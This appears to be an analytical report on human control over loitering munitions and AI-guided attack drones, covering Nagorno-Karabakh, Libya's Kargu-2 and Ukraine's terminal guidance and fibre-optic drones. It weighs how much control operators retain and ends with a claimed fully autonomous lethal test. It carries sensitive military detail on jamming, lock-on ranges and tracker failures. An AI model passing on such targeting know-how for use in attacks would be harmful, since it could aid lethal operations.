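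| Orbiter 1K | Aeronautics | 80 | 13 kg | 100 km | 2.5 hours |

The evidence that Azerbaijan used loitering munitions in the war varies in quality. Hikmet Hajiyev, a foreign policy adviser to the Azerbaijani government, publicly called the Harop very effective. Footage from October 2020 appears to show one Orbiter 1K that had crashed in Nagorno-Karabakh and another supporting a strike on Armenian artillery. Bode and Watts call reports of SkyStriker use unconfirmed, but they note that Oryx listed three SkyStrikers that had crashed and been captured. This is fairly good evidence that Azerbaijan flew SkyStrikers, but not that they hit anything. According to Bode and Watts, Armenia also deployed its own loitering munition, the HRSH, to little apparent effect. But Hecht counts Azerbaijan as the only side that used armed drones.

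Azerbaijan seems to have used its loitering munitions first against radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. This order matters for control because a radar can be detected by its transmissions, whereas a person or a machine has to recognise soldiers and supply trucks in an image.

One widely discussed strike hit part of an S-300, a Soviet-designed long-range air-defence system. Video from October 2020 suggests that a Harop destroyed the system's 36D6 search radar. Bode and Watts also quote the analyst Joël Postma on how the An-2 decoys helped in such attacks. When Armenian crews tracked the old biplanes, Postma writes, "the HAROP picked up the radar signal" and flew into the target.

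If Postma is right, the Harop worked much as a Harpy does, and it may be that no operator chose the particular radar. But it's also possible that the signals revealed roughly where the radar was and an operator then found it with the camera. The published evidence doesn't show which happened.

The strike on the Tor air-defence vehicle is less ambiguous. According to Hecht, the vehicle was already in a garage with its antenna folded, so the loitering munitions had no radar signal to follow. A person almost certainly selected the garage, either on a munition's video or by sending it coordinates from the drone that had tracked the vehicle there. In the second case, the munition's operator may never have seen the Tor. Hecht does not identify the type of munition.

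In an earlier attack, in April 2016, a Harop struck a bus during a brief outbreak of fighting and killed seven Armenian military volunteers, according to a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry. Bode and Watts think this may have been the first use of a loitering munition in combat, but they conclude that too little is known to say whether the volunteers were the first people killed by a "killer robot". But a bus does not transmit like an air-defence radar, so radar homing is unlikely. More likely, an operator picked the bus on video, as IAI says the Harop's operators do.

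Outsiders can't infer even this much about most of the strikes in 2020. They often can't tell which type of munition hit a target, and they don't know Azerbaijan's rules for using any type. Videos are little help because TB2s filmed most of them from a distance. A TB2's video can show a munition hitting a howitzer, but not what the munition's operator could see or whether that operator had approved the attack. Bode and Watts also could not establish whether Azerbaijan used loitering munitions in populated areas, although the wider fighting reached those areas.

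### What Bode and Watts found in 24 weapons

Little can be learned from individual strikes, so Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, looked for evidence in the weapons themselves. They wrote their study with Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, and they recommend a binding treaty. Their conclusions support a position they openly hold, but their catalogue of weapons gives references that readers can check.

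The researchers collected public information on 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries, including eight Israeli and four American models. They included weapons from both established and newer producers, some used in combat and a few that never entered service. They left out Iranian weapons such as the Shahed-136, partly because they had too little information on how automated these weapons were. Where possible they relied on manufacturers and defence ministries, and filled gaps with press reports, other catalogues and social media posts.

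Each catalogue entry describes flight, attack and human control over targeting separately, to distinguish weapons that only fly themselves from those that pick targets. All 24 models appear to have some automated navigation. Most makers advertise a human in the loop, and most models reportedly have an abort function.

The catalogue also shows a change in what the weapons are for. Three of the 24 are mainly for attacking radars, eight for attacking armour, and 13 for attacking people and unarmoured vehicles. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead, which throws out metal pieces to kill or wound people. In a later article for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts added that makers advertise 18 of the models for use in populated areas. The Harpy's narrow target profile is therefore not typical of the market.

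The finding most relevant to autonomy is that makers or other sources describe at least eight models as having target or object recognition software. Bode and Watts could not verify those descriptions. The eight include the American Switchblade 300 and 600 and South Korea's Devil Killer, which never found a buyer.

The count of eight does not measure how many of the weapons are autonomous. It leaves out the Harpy, presumably because the Harpy matches radio signals and does not need to recognise objects in a picture. It also leaves out Azerbaijan's three types, although Bode and Watts write elsewhere in the study that all three might be able to strike without human assessment. A weapon that does have recognition software may only draw a box around a vehicle and wait for its operator.

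### Does launching without a known target weaken control?

Bode and Watts argue that control can weaken at launch, before anyone approves a strike, because the operator does not yet know when, where or which particular target the weapon will hit. Whether an attack is lawful depends on such details, including how many civilians are nearby at that moment. The longer the weapon flies and the larger the area it covers, the less its operator can foresee.

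The area a loitering munition could strike grows with the square of its range. The Switchblade 300, which reaches 10 kilometres, could in principle strike anywhere within an area of about 300 square kilometres around its launcher. The Harop, which reaches 200 kilometres, could cover about 125,000 square kilometres. Crews normally confine the weapon to a much smaller area, which is an important form of control. Bode and Watts therefore want states to limit how long and over what area such weapons may operate.

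An operator's later approval does not fully solve the problem, in their view. The operator may be close to the fighting, with little time and a poor sense of what surrounds the target, and may also have several weapons to watch. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, claims that one person can control up to ten of them at once in a coordinated attack. If all ten find a possible target within a minute, the operator has about six seconds to consider each one.

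There is a good case that loitering munitions give operators more control than some other weapons do. A Harop's operator can look at the target after launch and change course or abort, whereas nobody can call back a mortar bomb. Bode and Watts acknowledge Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel's argument, which they quote, that loitering may help users tell combatants from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles. Bode and Watts answer that loitering munitions still involve "more generalized decision-making in targeting" and uncertainty about where a strike will happen.

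That answer is convincing for the Harpy, because its crew cannot correct a vague launch decision later. It is less convincing for a Harop with a working data link. Launching a Harop mostly sends a camera to an area, and the operator decides later whether to attack, with fresher information than a mortar crew usually has. Uncertainty at launch weakens control only to the extent that this later decision is rushed, poorly informed or missing.

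Bode and Watts also worry that armies' habits gradually set the standard for acceptable control. If many states use weapons whose operators do little more than confirm a target, governments may come to treat that as enough control without ever debating it.

### What makers mean by "autonomous"

The evidence for hidden autonomy comes largely from marketing, which is easy to misread. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told *Wired* in March 2022 that makers talk up autonomy, but that it often means "flight corrections and manoeuvring to hit a target identified by a human operator". Bode and Watts quote this remark in their study, which appeared more than a year later.

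Some manufacturers use "fully autonomous" to describe loitering munitions whose software pursues a target after a person has chosen it. Elbit calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". An Elbit official described the operator's work as "really just dragging and dropping an icon on the screen", and the company says the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for the Warmate, which attacks a target that someone has already selected.

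Horowitz's point does not refute every claim. The Harpy does select which radar to attack. Early press coverage described the Orbiter 1K as able to scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently, but later coverage described an operator flying it or watching its video throughout. Wahid Nawabi, the head of AeroVironment, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", according to Bode and Watts. He was describing what the company could build or enable, which does not establish that any army has used a Switchblade that way.

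Makers also have reasons to understate autonomy. After a United Nations report suggested that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked without an operator's supervision, its maker stopped advertising it as autonomous and began to stress the human in the loop. Bode and Watts think the maker probably changed only the wording, not the weapon. Makers may thus describe the same product quite differently to buyers who want advanced technology and to diplomats who worry about killer robots.

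Watts and Bode note in the catalogue that they have neither used the weapons nor seen them tested, and that they "cannot claim to know" whether armed forces have fielded the latent functions. An army may forbid a mode that its weapon has, or may use a mode that the maker plays down. The study is good evidence that the technical barrier to removing the operator is low for some models, but much weaker evidence about how often operators have lacked control in practice.

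### What IAI offered in 2025

Five years after the war, IAI was still selling weapons both with and without an operator's decision to attack, and it presented each arrangement as an advantage. Its brochure *HARPY* (October 2025) calls the Harpy "fully autonomous and independent" and advertises that it searches for, identifies and attacks radars. In the Harop brochure from the same month, IAI promises "man-in-the-loop attack" and an abort function.

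These brochures show what IAI wanted to sell, but not how its customers use either weapon. They count against the idea that all makers are moving steadily towards removing the operator, though Baykar's demonstration of attack drones in April 2026 may support it.

IAI also advertises that the Harop is immune to jamming of satellite navigation. That helps the weapon reach its area and keep circling there, but an operator also needs a working data link to choose a target or abort an attack. If the enemy jams that link, a Harop that depends on its operator can keep flying, but no one can direct it to a target.

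## How does jamming in Ukraine move the end of an attack from pilot to drone?

Unlike a Harop, an FPV drone usually crashes if it loses its data link, because its pilot steers it over that link. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's links so heavily that both have looked for ways to finish an attack despite the jamming. One is terminal guidance software, which takes over for the last stretch and can complete the attack without the pilot. Another is to replace the radio with a long optical fibre, which keeps the pilot connected until impact.

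### Why the link fails near the target

After six months on a Ukrainian drone team, Jajcay wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that the unreliable radio link is by far the greatest obstacle to using FPV drones well. The pilot may be up to 10 kilometres from the target. As the drone descends towards a vehicle or a trench, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot's antenna and weaken the signal. Pilots sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and let momentum carry it in after they had lost control. Even some hand-flown attacks therefore ended with a few seconds in which nobody could abort.

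Jamming is often worst near the target, because jammers tend to be next to whatever they protect. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. As a drone approaches one of these jammers, the radio noise gets stronger while the pilot's signal gets weaker. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the sorties that Jajcay's team flew, and jammers on the team's own side, switched on without warning, did so in about another 3%.

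Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, CSIS reports, long enough for a fast vehicle to leave the spot where the pilot sees it. A satellite link can also fail during the dive, when a pilot most needs to see and steer. The Hornet, a larger attack drone that Ukraine uses, communicates through Starlink and can lose the signal in a sharp turn or a steep dive, according to a Ukrainian military analyst in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

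### What happens after the pilot marks a target

Manufacturers often call terminal guidance "last-mile targeting". The pilot flies to the area, finds an object on the video and marks it, which starts what pilots call a lock. The software then follows the object's image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. This tracking and steering requires no signal from the pilot, so the attack continues if the link drops. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the software took over flying. With another widely used system, the VGI-9, the pilot can still make small corrections after the lock, but only while the link works.

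Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the lock to focus tracking on a digital camera. Basic tracking software works the same way whether the pilot marks a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher, and it would also follow a school bus. Any judgement about what the object is, and whether the law allows an attack on it, has to come before the pilot marks it or while the link still allows an abort.

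Target recognition is separate from terminal guidance, though some products combine them. CSIS describes software from the Ukrainian company ZIR that detects objects and sorts them into types, including infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars. It can lock on from a kilometre away. A person still chooses the target if a pilot must confirm one of the objects the software has found, but not if the software locks on without waiting for confirmation.

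The software's labels are also crude, and even a correct one, such as "minivan", does not show who is inside the vehicle. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that such software can tell a tank from a human, but that the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved".

One experiment falls between tracking and recognition. In a test that the Kyiv Independent described, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from several angles, and a cheap attack drone then used those pictures to find the same car. People had chosen the car, but the software had to find it again without help. Developers hope to do this over distances of 100 kilometres or more, which would take over an hour at 25 metres a second.

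### How long is an attack beyond recall?

How long the pilot is unable to abort the attack depends on how far the drone is from the target when the pilot locks on. A drone flying at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour) takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres and 80 seconds to cover 2 kilometres. According to CSIS, target recognition once worked from about 300 metres. By early 2025 it allowed a lock from an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The table shows how far a pedestrian and a car could travel while the drone covers each distance.

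| Distance at lock | Time to impact | A person walking at 5 km/h | A car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12 seconds | 17 m | 170 m |
| 500 m | 20 seconds | 28 m | 280 m |
| 1 km | 40 seconds | 56 m | 560 m |
| 2 km | 80 seconds | 110 m | 1,100 m |

A civilian can walk out of a house and reach a vehicle outside within 20 seconds. An ambulance can arrive from a kilometre away within 80 seconds, and a crew can abandon its vehicle and surrender in the same time.

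These are maximum times for a stationary target, because a pilot can still abort while the link lasts, if the system allows it. If the pilot locks on at 500 metres and a jammer cuts the link at 300, the pilot has eight seconds to change course, followed by 12 seconds with no control. If the total link delay is two to three seconds, the pilot cannot call off the attack in the last 50 to 75 metres, even without jamming.

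The time a drone takes to reach a target also depends on how the target is moving. If a truck 500 metres away is driving away at 10 metres a second, a drone flying at 25 metres a second gains on it at only 15 metres a second and takes 33 seconds to reach it. If the truck is driving towards the drone at the same speed, the drone reaches it in about 14 seconds.

Locking on from further away also gives the pilot a worse view of the target. Through the same lens, a vehicle at 2 kilometres takes up a sixteenth as much of the screen as it does at 500 metres. Zoom or a second drone watching the target can make up for some of that. Otherwise the pilot has to decide with less information, and the decision has to remain right for longer before the drone hits.

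There have long been periods in an attack when no one can abort it, but terminal guidance changes what happens when a drone loses its link to the pilot. Previously, the drone crashed or coasted, which often ended the attack on the marked target. This was a poor safeguard for civilians, since a falling drone can explode anywhere. With terminal guidance, the drone continues the attack, and the pilot may not find out whether the situation has changed.

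### When the lock slips

A tracker can also steer the drone into something that nobody marked. A basic tracker follows a patch of the picture by looking for the best match in each new frame. If the target drives into shadow or behind a tree, the patch changes, and the best match may be part of the background or another vehicle.

Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition whose operator can lock it on to a target, but the lock has sometimes failed. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The institute links this to wider glitches in the Lancet's lock in late 2023 and early 2024, which may not affect later versions. Ukrainian systems have had problems too. A pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested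 AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked badly when a vehicle was driving over uneven ground.

If a drone hits debris by mistake, the army loses the drone but no one is hurt. On a street, the same error could send the drone into the car behind the one the pilot marked, after the pilot can no longer stop it.

Developers have reduced the problem by giving the tracker some ability to recognise objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told the Kyiv Independent that its software can keep tracking a vehicle passing through shadow or a soldier under trees, where a lock on a set of pixels would fail. This should mean fewer strikes on the wrong object, but it also makes following a target harder to distinguish from finding one. If two similar trucks pass under a bridge and the software picks up the wrong one on the far side, the drone will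 be attacking a truck selected by the software rather than the pilot.

### The Molniya and the missing mark

The Molniya is a small Russian attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Knowing that a drone is a Molniya is not enough to tell how much control its operator has. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian sources published footage in September 2025 of Molniya-2 drones striking targets while connected to fibre-optic cables. A pilot presumably steered those drones to impact.

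In another Molniya attack, by contrast, software seems to have selected the target. On 6 July 2026 the drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation by Kramer (2026). Operators had sent it towards the station, but the software chose the target in the final stretch, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet that relayed the findings. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

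Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage found images of terrain for navigation and templates of targets in the drone's memory, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. A simple tracker needs only the piece of video that the pilot has marked, while a template allows software to look for an object that nobody has marked. If they are right about the templates, this Molniya went beyond terminal guidance. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) contrasts the attack with the common use of AI in the last stage of strikes that people have planned.

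### Does terminal guidance make drones hit more often?

Drones that guide themselves at the end of an attack almost certainly succeed more often, but the published figures don't show how much more often. CSIS reports that guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that the rate rose from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from one brigade that used his company's products. The company has an interest in reporting a large improvement, and neither publication describes a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance.

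The hit rate without guidance is uncertain too. CSIS gives about 10–15% for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Jajcay's records show hits on 43% of sorties, or 20–30% when missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference are included. Much of the apparent benefit of guidance could come from comparing guided drones with those flown by a weak crew, or from counting attempts differently.

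Jajcay's figures also allow a rough check of CSIS's. If terminal guidance had turned every sortie lost to enemy jamming into a hit, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. That is within CSIS's range but less than double the original rate, whereas CSIS reports a three- or fourfold increase. Even 74% is a best case, because a jammer may cut the link before the pilot has found a target to mark, and some warheads fail to explode. The improvement could well be larger for less skilled crews, since the software also does the most difficult flying.

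A "hit" is also imprecise. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that they expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably reach the tank or trench, but not a precise point on it. This hardly matters for an isolated tank, but it could put people standing near a target at risk.

The military appeal is clear even if the true improvement is half as large. At a 15% hit rate, an army needs about seven drones on average for each hit, and at 75% it needs fewer than one and a half. CSIS reports a similar reduction, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two. Soldiers can also learn to operate these systems in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Jajcay describes a basic FPV course of about five weeks. The short course teaches soldiers to use the guidance but can't replace instruction in deciding what to attack.

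### How widely does each side use it?

Ukraine began buying about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. The estimate doesn't show how many such drones Ukraine went on to buy.

Later accounts agree that terminal guidance spread quickly, but they don't give the percentage of drones that have it. The Kyiv Independent calls it "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025. Larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, and that spring they began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front. Axe thinks guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem that Jajcay described.

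Price is no longer a major barrier to adoption. *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, lists an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's guidance at $448. By July 2026, a guided Ukrainian drone costing about $500 had reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away (Amir 2026, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*).

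People still choose the targets for most of this software. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* described AI in the sector as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". The analyst 24 Канал quoted in August also said operators make the final choice of target.

The evidence for Russia is thinner. Beyond the Lancet and the Molniya, it includes a Ukrainian commander's statement to Washington Monthly (2025) that Russian forces could fit ordinary FPV drones with navigation components from the Lancet. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (October 2026) reported that both sides were using drones with AI and that autonomy was increasing. This evidence shows that Russia uses such software, but it isn't enough to estimate what share of its drones have terminal guidance.

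### A cable that keeps the pilot in control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel along the cable as light, so radio jamming and hills between the drone and its pilot don't affect them. The pilot can watch the target and steer until impact, and so can still stop the attack. The video is also usually clearer than it is over radio, which helps the pilot decide whether to stop.

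| | Radio link only | Radio link with terminal guidance | Fibre-optic cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers at the end? | The pilot, if the link holds | Software | The pilot |
| What if the enemy jams the link? | The drone usually crashes or coasts | The attack continues | The pilot keeps control |
| Can the pilot abort at the end? | Only while the link holds | Only while the link holds, if the system allows it | Yes, unless the cable breaks |

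Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. After Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk border region in August 2024, these drones helped make their position there unsustainable over seven months, according to the Atlantic Council. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on last-mile targeting while Russia simply attached cables to its drones, which proved far more effective. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that both sides had struggled with machine learning on the front line and turned to producing more fibre-optic drones.

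Ukraine has since caught up considerably. Its forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through state contracts in 2025, and in 2026 the state had delivered more than 92% as many by April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is at least 85,000 a month. By comparison, Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported in January that a Russian manufacturer claimed Russia made up to 50,000 a month of one model, the Knyaz Vandal. In the same article, a Ukrainian drone commander said state deliveries met only about a third of units' demand.

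*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Another Kyiv Independent report describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. Both can be true because the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but the Guard's use of fibre-optic drones shows that better software has not made the cable obsolete.

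A drone that carries a spool of cable is larger, heavier and slower, as the analyst Samuel Bendett explains in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*. Jajcay, who had not flown one, reports that the cable can snag, and that the drone can't easily circle or double back without tangling it. Because of this, a pilot who aborts may not be able to go round for a second look, though they can still steer away from a civilian and crash in a field. But the drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours with its camera on, which gives the pilot more time than an ordinary FPV flight does.

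Range is becoming less of a constraint. Observers have recorded fibre-optic cables of up to 50 kilometres, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026), and a Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026). Cost is a bigger problem. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a typical radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's guidance module at $50 to $100. Shorter cables cost less, but over long distances keeping the pilot connected now costs an army much more than letting software finish the attack.

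### A guided missile, or a step towards autonomy?

Terminal guidance works much as some anti-tank missiles have for decades. A soldier picks a target, the missile locks on, and it flies there without further commands. UNITED24 Media describes The Fourth Law's guidance this way, as "fire-and-forget". On this reading, software has changed the price of a guided missile and the number of soldiers who have one, but a person still decides what to attack. The CCW expert group's draft definition supports this reading because the pilot selects the target. An AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard made a similar distinction in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calling the existing functions "task-level autonomy".

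The comparison is most accurate at short range. A missile averaging 150 metres a second would cover 2 kilometres in about 13 seconds, while the drone in the earlier example takes 80. The drone's pilot therefore has to foresee much more than the soldier firing the missile.

Others see terminal guidance as a step towards autonomous attack, with good reason. One of its developers, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that terminal guidance was the first of five stages towards full autonomy, and that the company was already testing automatic targeting, a later stage. Once a drone can fly to an area and finish an attack unaided, the main thing it lacks is software to choose the target. Amy McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting", a phrase from the subtitle of *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe,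 2026). One such incentive is saving manpower, since automation lets one operator handle more drones.

The missile comparison is the better description of a pilot who marks a clearly visible tank at 300 metres, but it is weaker as a prediction. Terminal guidance can defeat a jammer with a radius of 300 metres because the pilot can lock on from outside that radius. If jamming cuts the link several kilometres out, the pilot never sees a target to mark, and better tracking won't help. The army then needs a link that survives jamming, such as a cable, or a drone that can find its own target. Cable is expensive, which makes the second option more attractive. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade already uses such a drone, the Bumblebee, which can pick out a target, lock on and attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua.

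## Have drones attacked people with no operator in control?

The Bumblebee's ability to attack without a pilot doesn't show that anyone has used it that way against people. A convincing case would need evidence that the weapon chose its own target, that nobody could call it off, and that it hit someone. The best-known reports, from Libya in 2020 and the war in Ukraine, each provide some of this evidence, but none has yet provided all of it in public.

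### What the UN Panel wrote about Libya

In April 2019 forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-recognised government. Turkey sent the government drones, air defences and advisers, in breach of a UN arms embargo, and by June 2020 Haftar's forces had retreated from the capital. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the embargo for the Security Council, described the campaign in a report. Almost every later claim that a "killer robot" attacked people in Libya comes from two sentences in that report.

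The Panel reported that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It identified the drones as uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

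The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with four rotors, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

The Panel claimed less than many headlines suggested. Because the first sentence uses the word "or", it could be accurate even if remotely piloted aircraft had made nearly all the attacks. The second describes what the weapons were programmed to do. It reads more like a product description than an account of an event, and it doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 hit anyone while disconnected from its operator. The Panel doesn't give a place, date or victim for such a strike, or identify who launched the weapons.

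The sentence about programming also has no footnote. The Panel cites a confidential source for a claim about Turkish jamming equipment in the same paragraph, and an earlier footnote on the campaign lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses and social media commentary. The Panel may have heard about the Kargu-2's programming from someone who had seen its settings, or it may have relied on STM's advertising.

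The attack probably happened after March 2020, the month journalists usually give. The government announced its offensive on 27 March, and the pursuit of retreating forces came later. The Panel identified the Kargu-2 in Libya on 27 May 2020, according to its table of embargo violations.

Some readers also took the report to attribute deaths to autonomous weapons, which it doesn't do. James Vincent of The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. In the report, it refers to their Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. Vincent did correctly note that the Panel never says outright that autonomous weapons killed people.

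The same table lists another loitering munition on the government's side, an Israeli Harpy that the Panel identified on 6 April 2020 and that attracted far less attention. The Panel does not report that a Harpy in its autonomous mode hit a Pantsir and injured its crew, but such a strike would be at least as good an example of an attack on people with no operator in control.

### Denials and other explanations

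STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the company's drones attack autonomously. According to EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the attack. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish armed forces' procedure for the final order was "far from any ambiguity". But *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that Demir acknowledged that Turkish platforms could use the technology.

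Both men had an obvious interest in denying the story, and neither denial settles it. Demir described the rules of the Turkish armed forces, but Libyan fighters may have launched the drones. Güleryüz described how STM says the weapon works, but STM's earlier advertising, quoted by Vincent, said the drone used machine learning to respond to "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". That advertising seemed to offer the capability that STM was denying by the time of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

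*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises another possibility, that an operator chose the targets and terminal guidance just completed the attacks. If the drones only locked on to targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles than to killer robots. The Panel's word "find" suggests that the drones also searched for targets, since a drone doesn't need to find a target already marked for it. But the phrase is unsourced, so it is weak evidence.

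The government's forces were also using howitzers, rockets and armed TB2s against the same retreating troops, which makes it hard to attribute any injuries to the Kargu-2. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, made a similar point to Vincent and said that "we don't necessarily know" whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 autonomously.

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, did much to bring the passage to public attention in May 2021. He wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of its kind, as WRVO (2021), an American public radio station, reported. Many people took his article to mean that a drone had killed someone without human control. He told Vincent that the UN report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons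 aren't science fiction* (2021), he said that nobody knew whether an operator had used the autonomous mode against people, but "we know the weapon can".

Kallenborn was right to separate the question of whether the Kargu-2 can attack without an operator from whether it has done so, although the evidence that it can rests largely on STM's own claims. The Panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya despite the embargo, but weak evidence that one attacked people without an operator.

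Kallenborn also explained that such an attack would matter, even though the Harpy is much older, because software that looks for soldiers in a video image could mistake a child for a target. A Harpy won't do this because it targets powerful radars, which a child walking down a street doesn't carry.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies also lists the Kargu in Azerbaijan's inventory, which has led some to suspect that Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh. An inventory doesn't show when a weapon arrived or whether anyone fired it. The wreckage and footage from the 2020 war discussed earlier show Israeli loitering munitions, and none of it shows a Kargu in use.

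### Ukraine's "Terminator" test

A more direct claim came from the side that launched the weapons, in remarks by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that New Scientist published on 10 June 2026. He described a secret battlefield test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. The drones were fully autonomous and "set to destroy anything in a given area", according to a summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

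Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front, then searched for targets by themselves in what their makers called "Terminator" mode. Nobody could watch or redirect them. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). Ukrainian pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed one truck.

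If this account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under almost any definition, because people chose the area, the time and the mode, and then had no further influence. They could not have stopped the drones from attacking a wounded soldier, a medic or a civilian who had stayed behind.

But nobody saw the attacks. The pilots arrived afterwards and inferred what had happened from bodies and a damaged truck. The area was heavily contested, so artillery or piloted drones could have hit the same soldiers before the test, or between the test and the inspection. Footage from before the launch would help rule this out, as would the wreckage of a quadcopter beside the truck, but neither has been made public.

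Kokhanovskyy also told reporters, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." But if each drone could attack only once, and the two soldiers were not in the truck, only about three of the ten drones produced a confirmed result. Several may have attacked the same target, and others may have crashed or found nothing. Without video, the people who launched the drones couldn't tell which of these had happened.

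The date of the test is also uncertain. "Two years ago" would put it in mid-2024, the date used in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Some accounts instead place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's main counteroffensive, which included the area around Bakhmut, began in June 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking around Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have rounded three years down to two, or the "counteroffensive" may have been a small local attack in 2024. The location doesn't help determine the year because it fits both.

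Two things make the account more believable. Ukrainian developers could by then have built the software needed to detect a truck or a person and steer towards it. Kokhanovskyy was also disclosing something that fits poorly with his government's official policy, at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. But he develops drones for a living, and a story about unstoppable drones is good publicity. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test.

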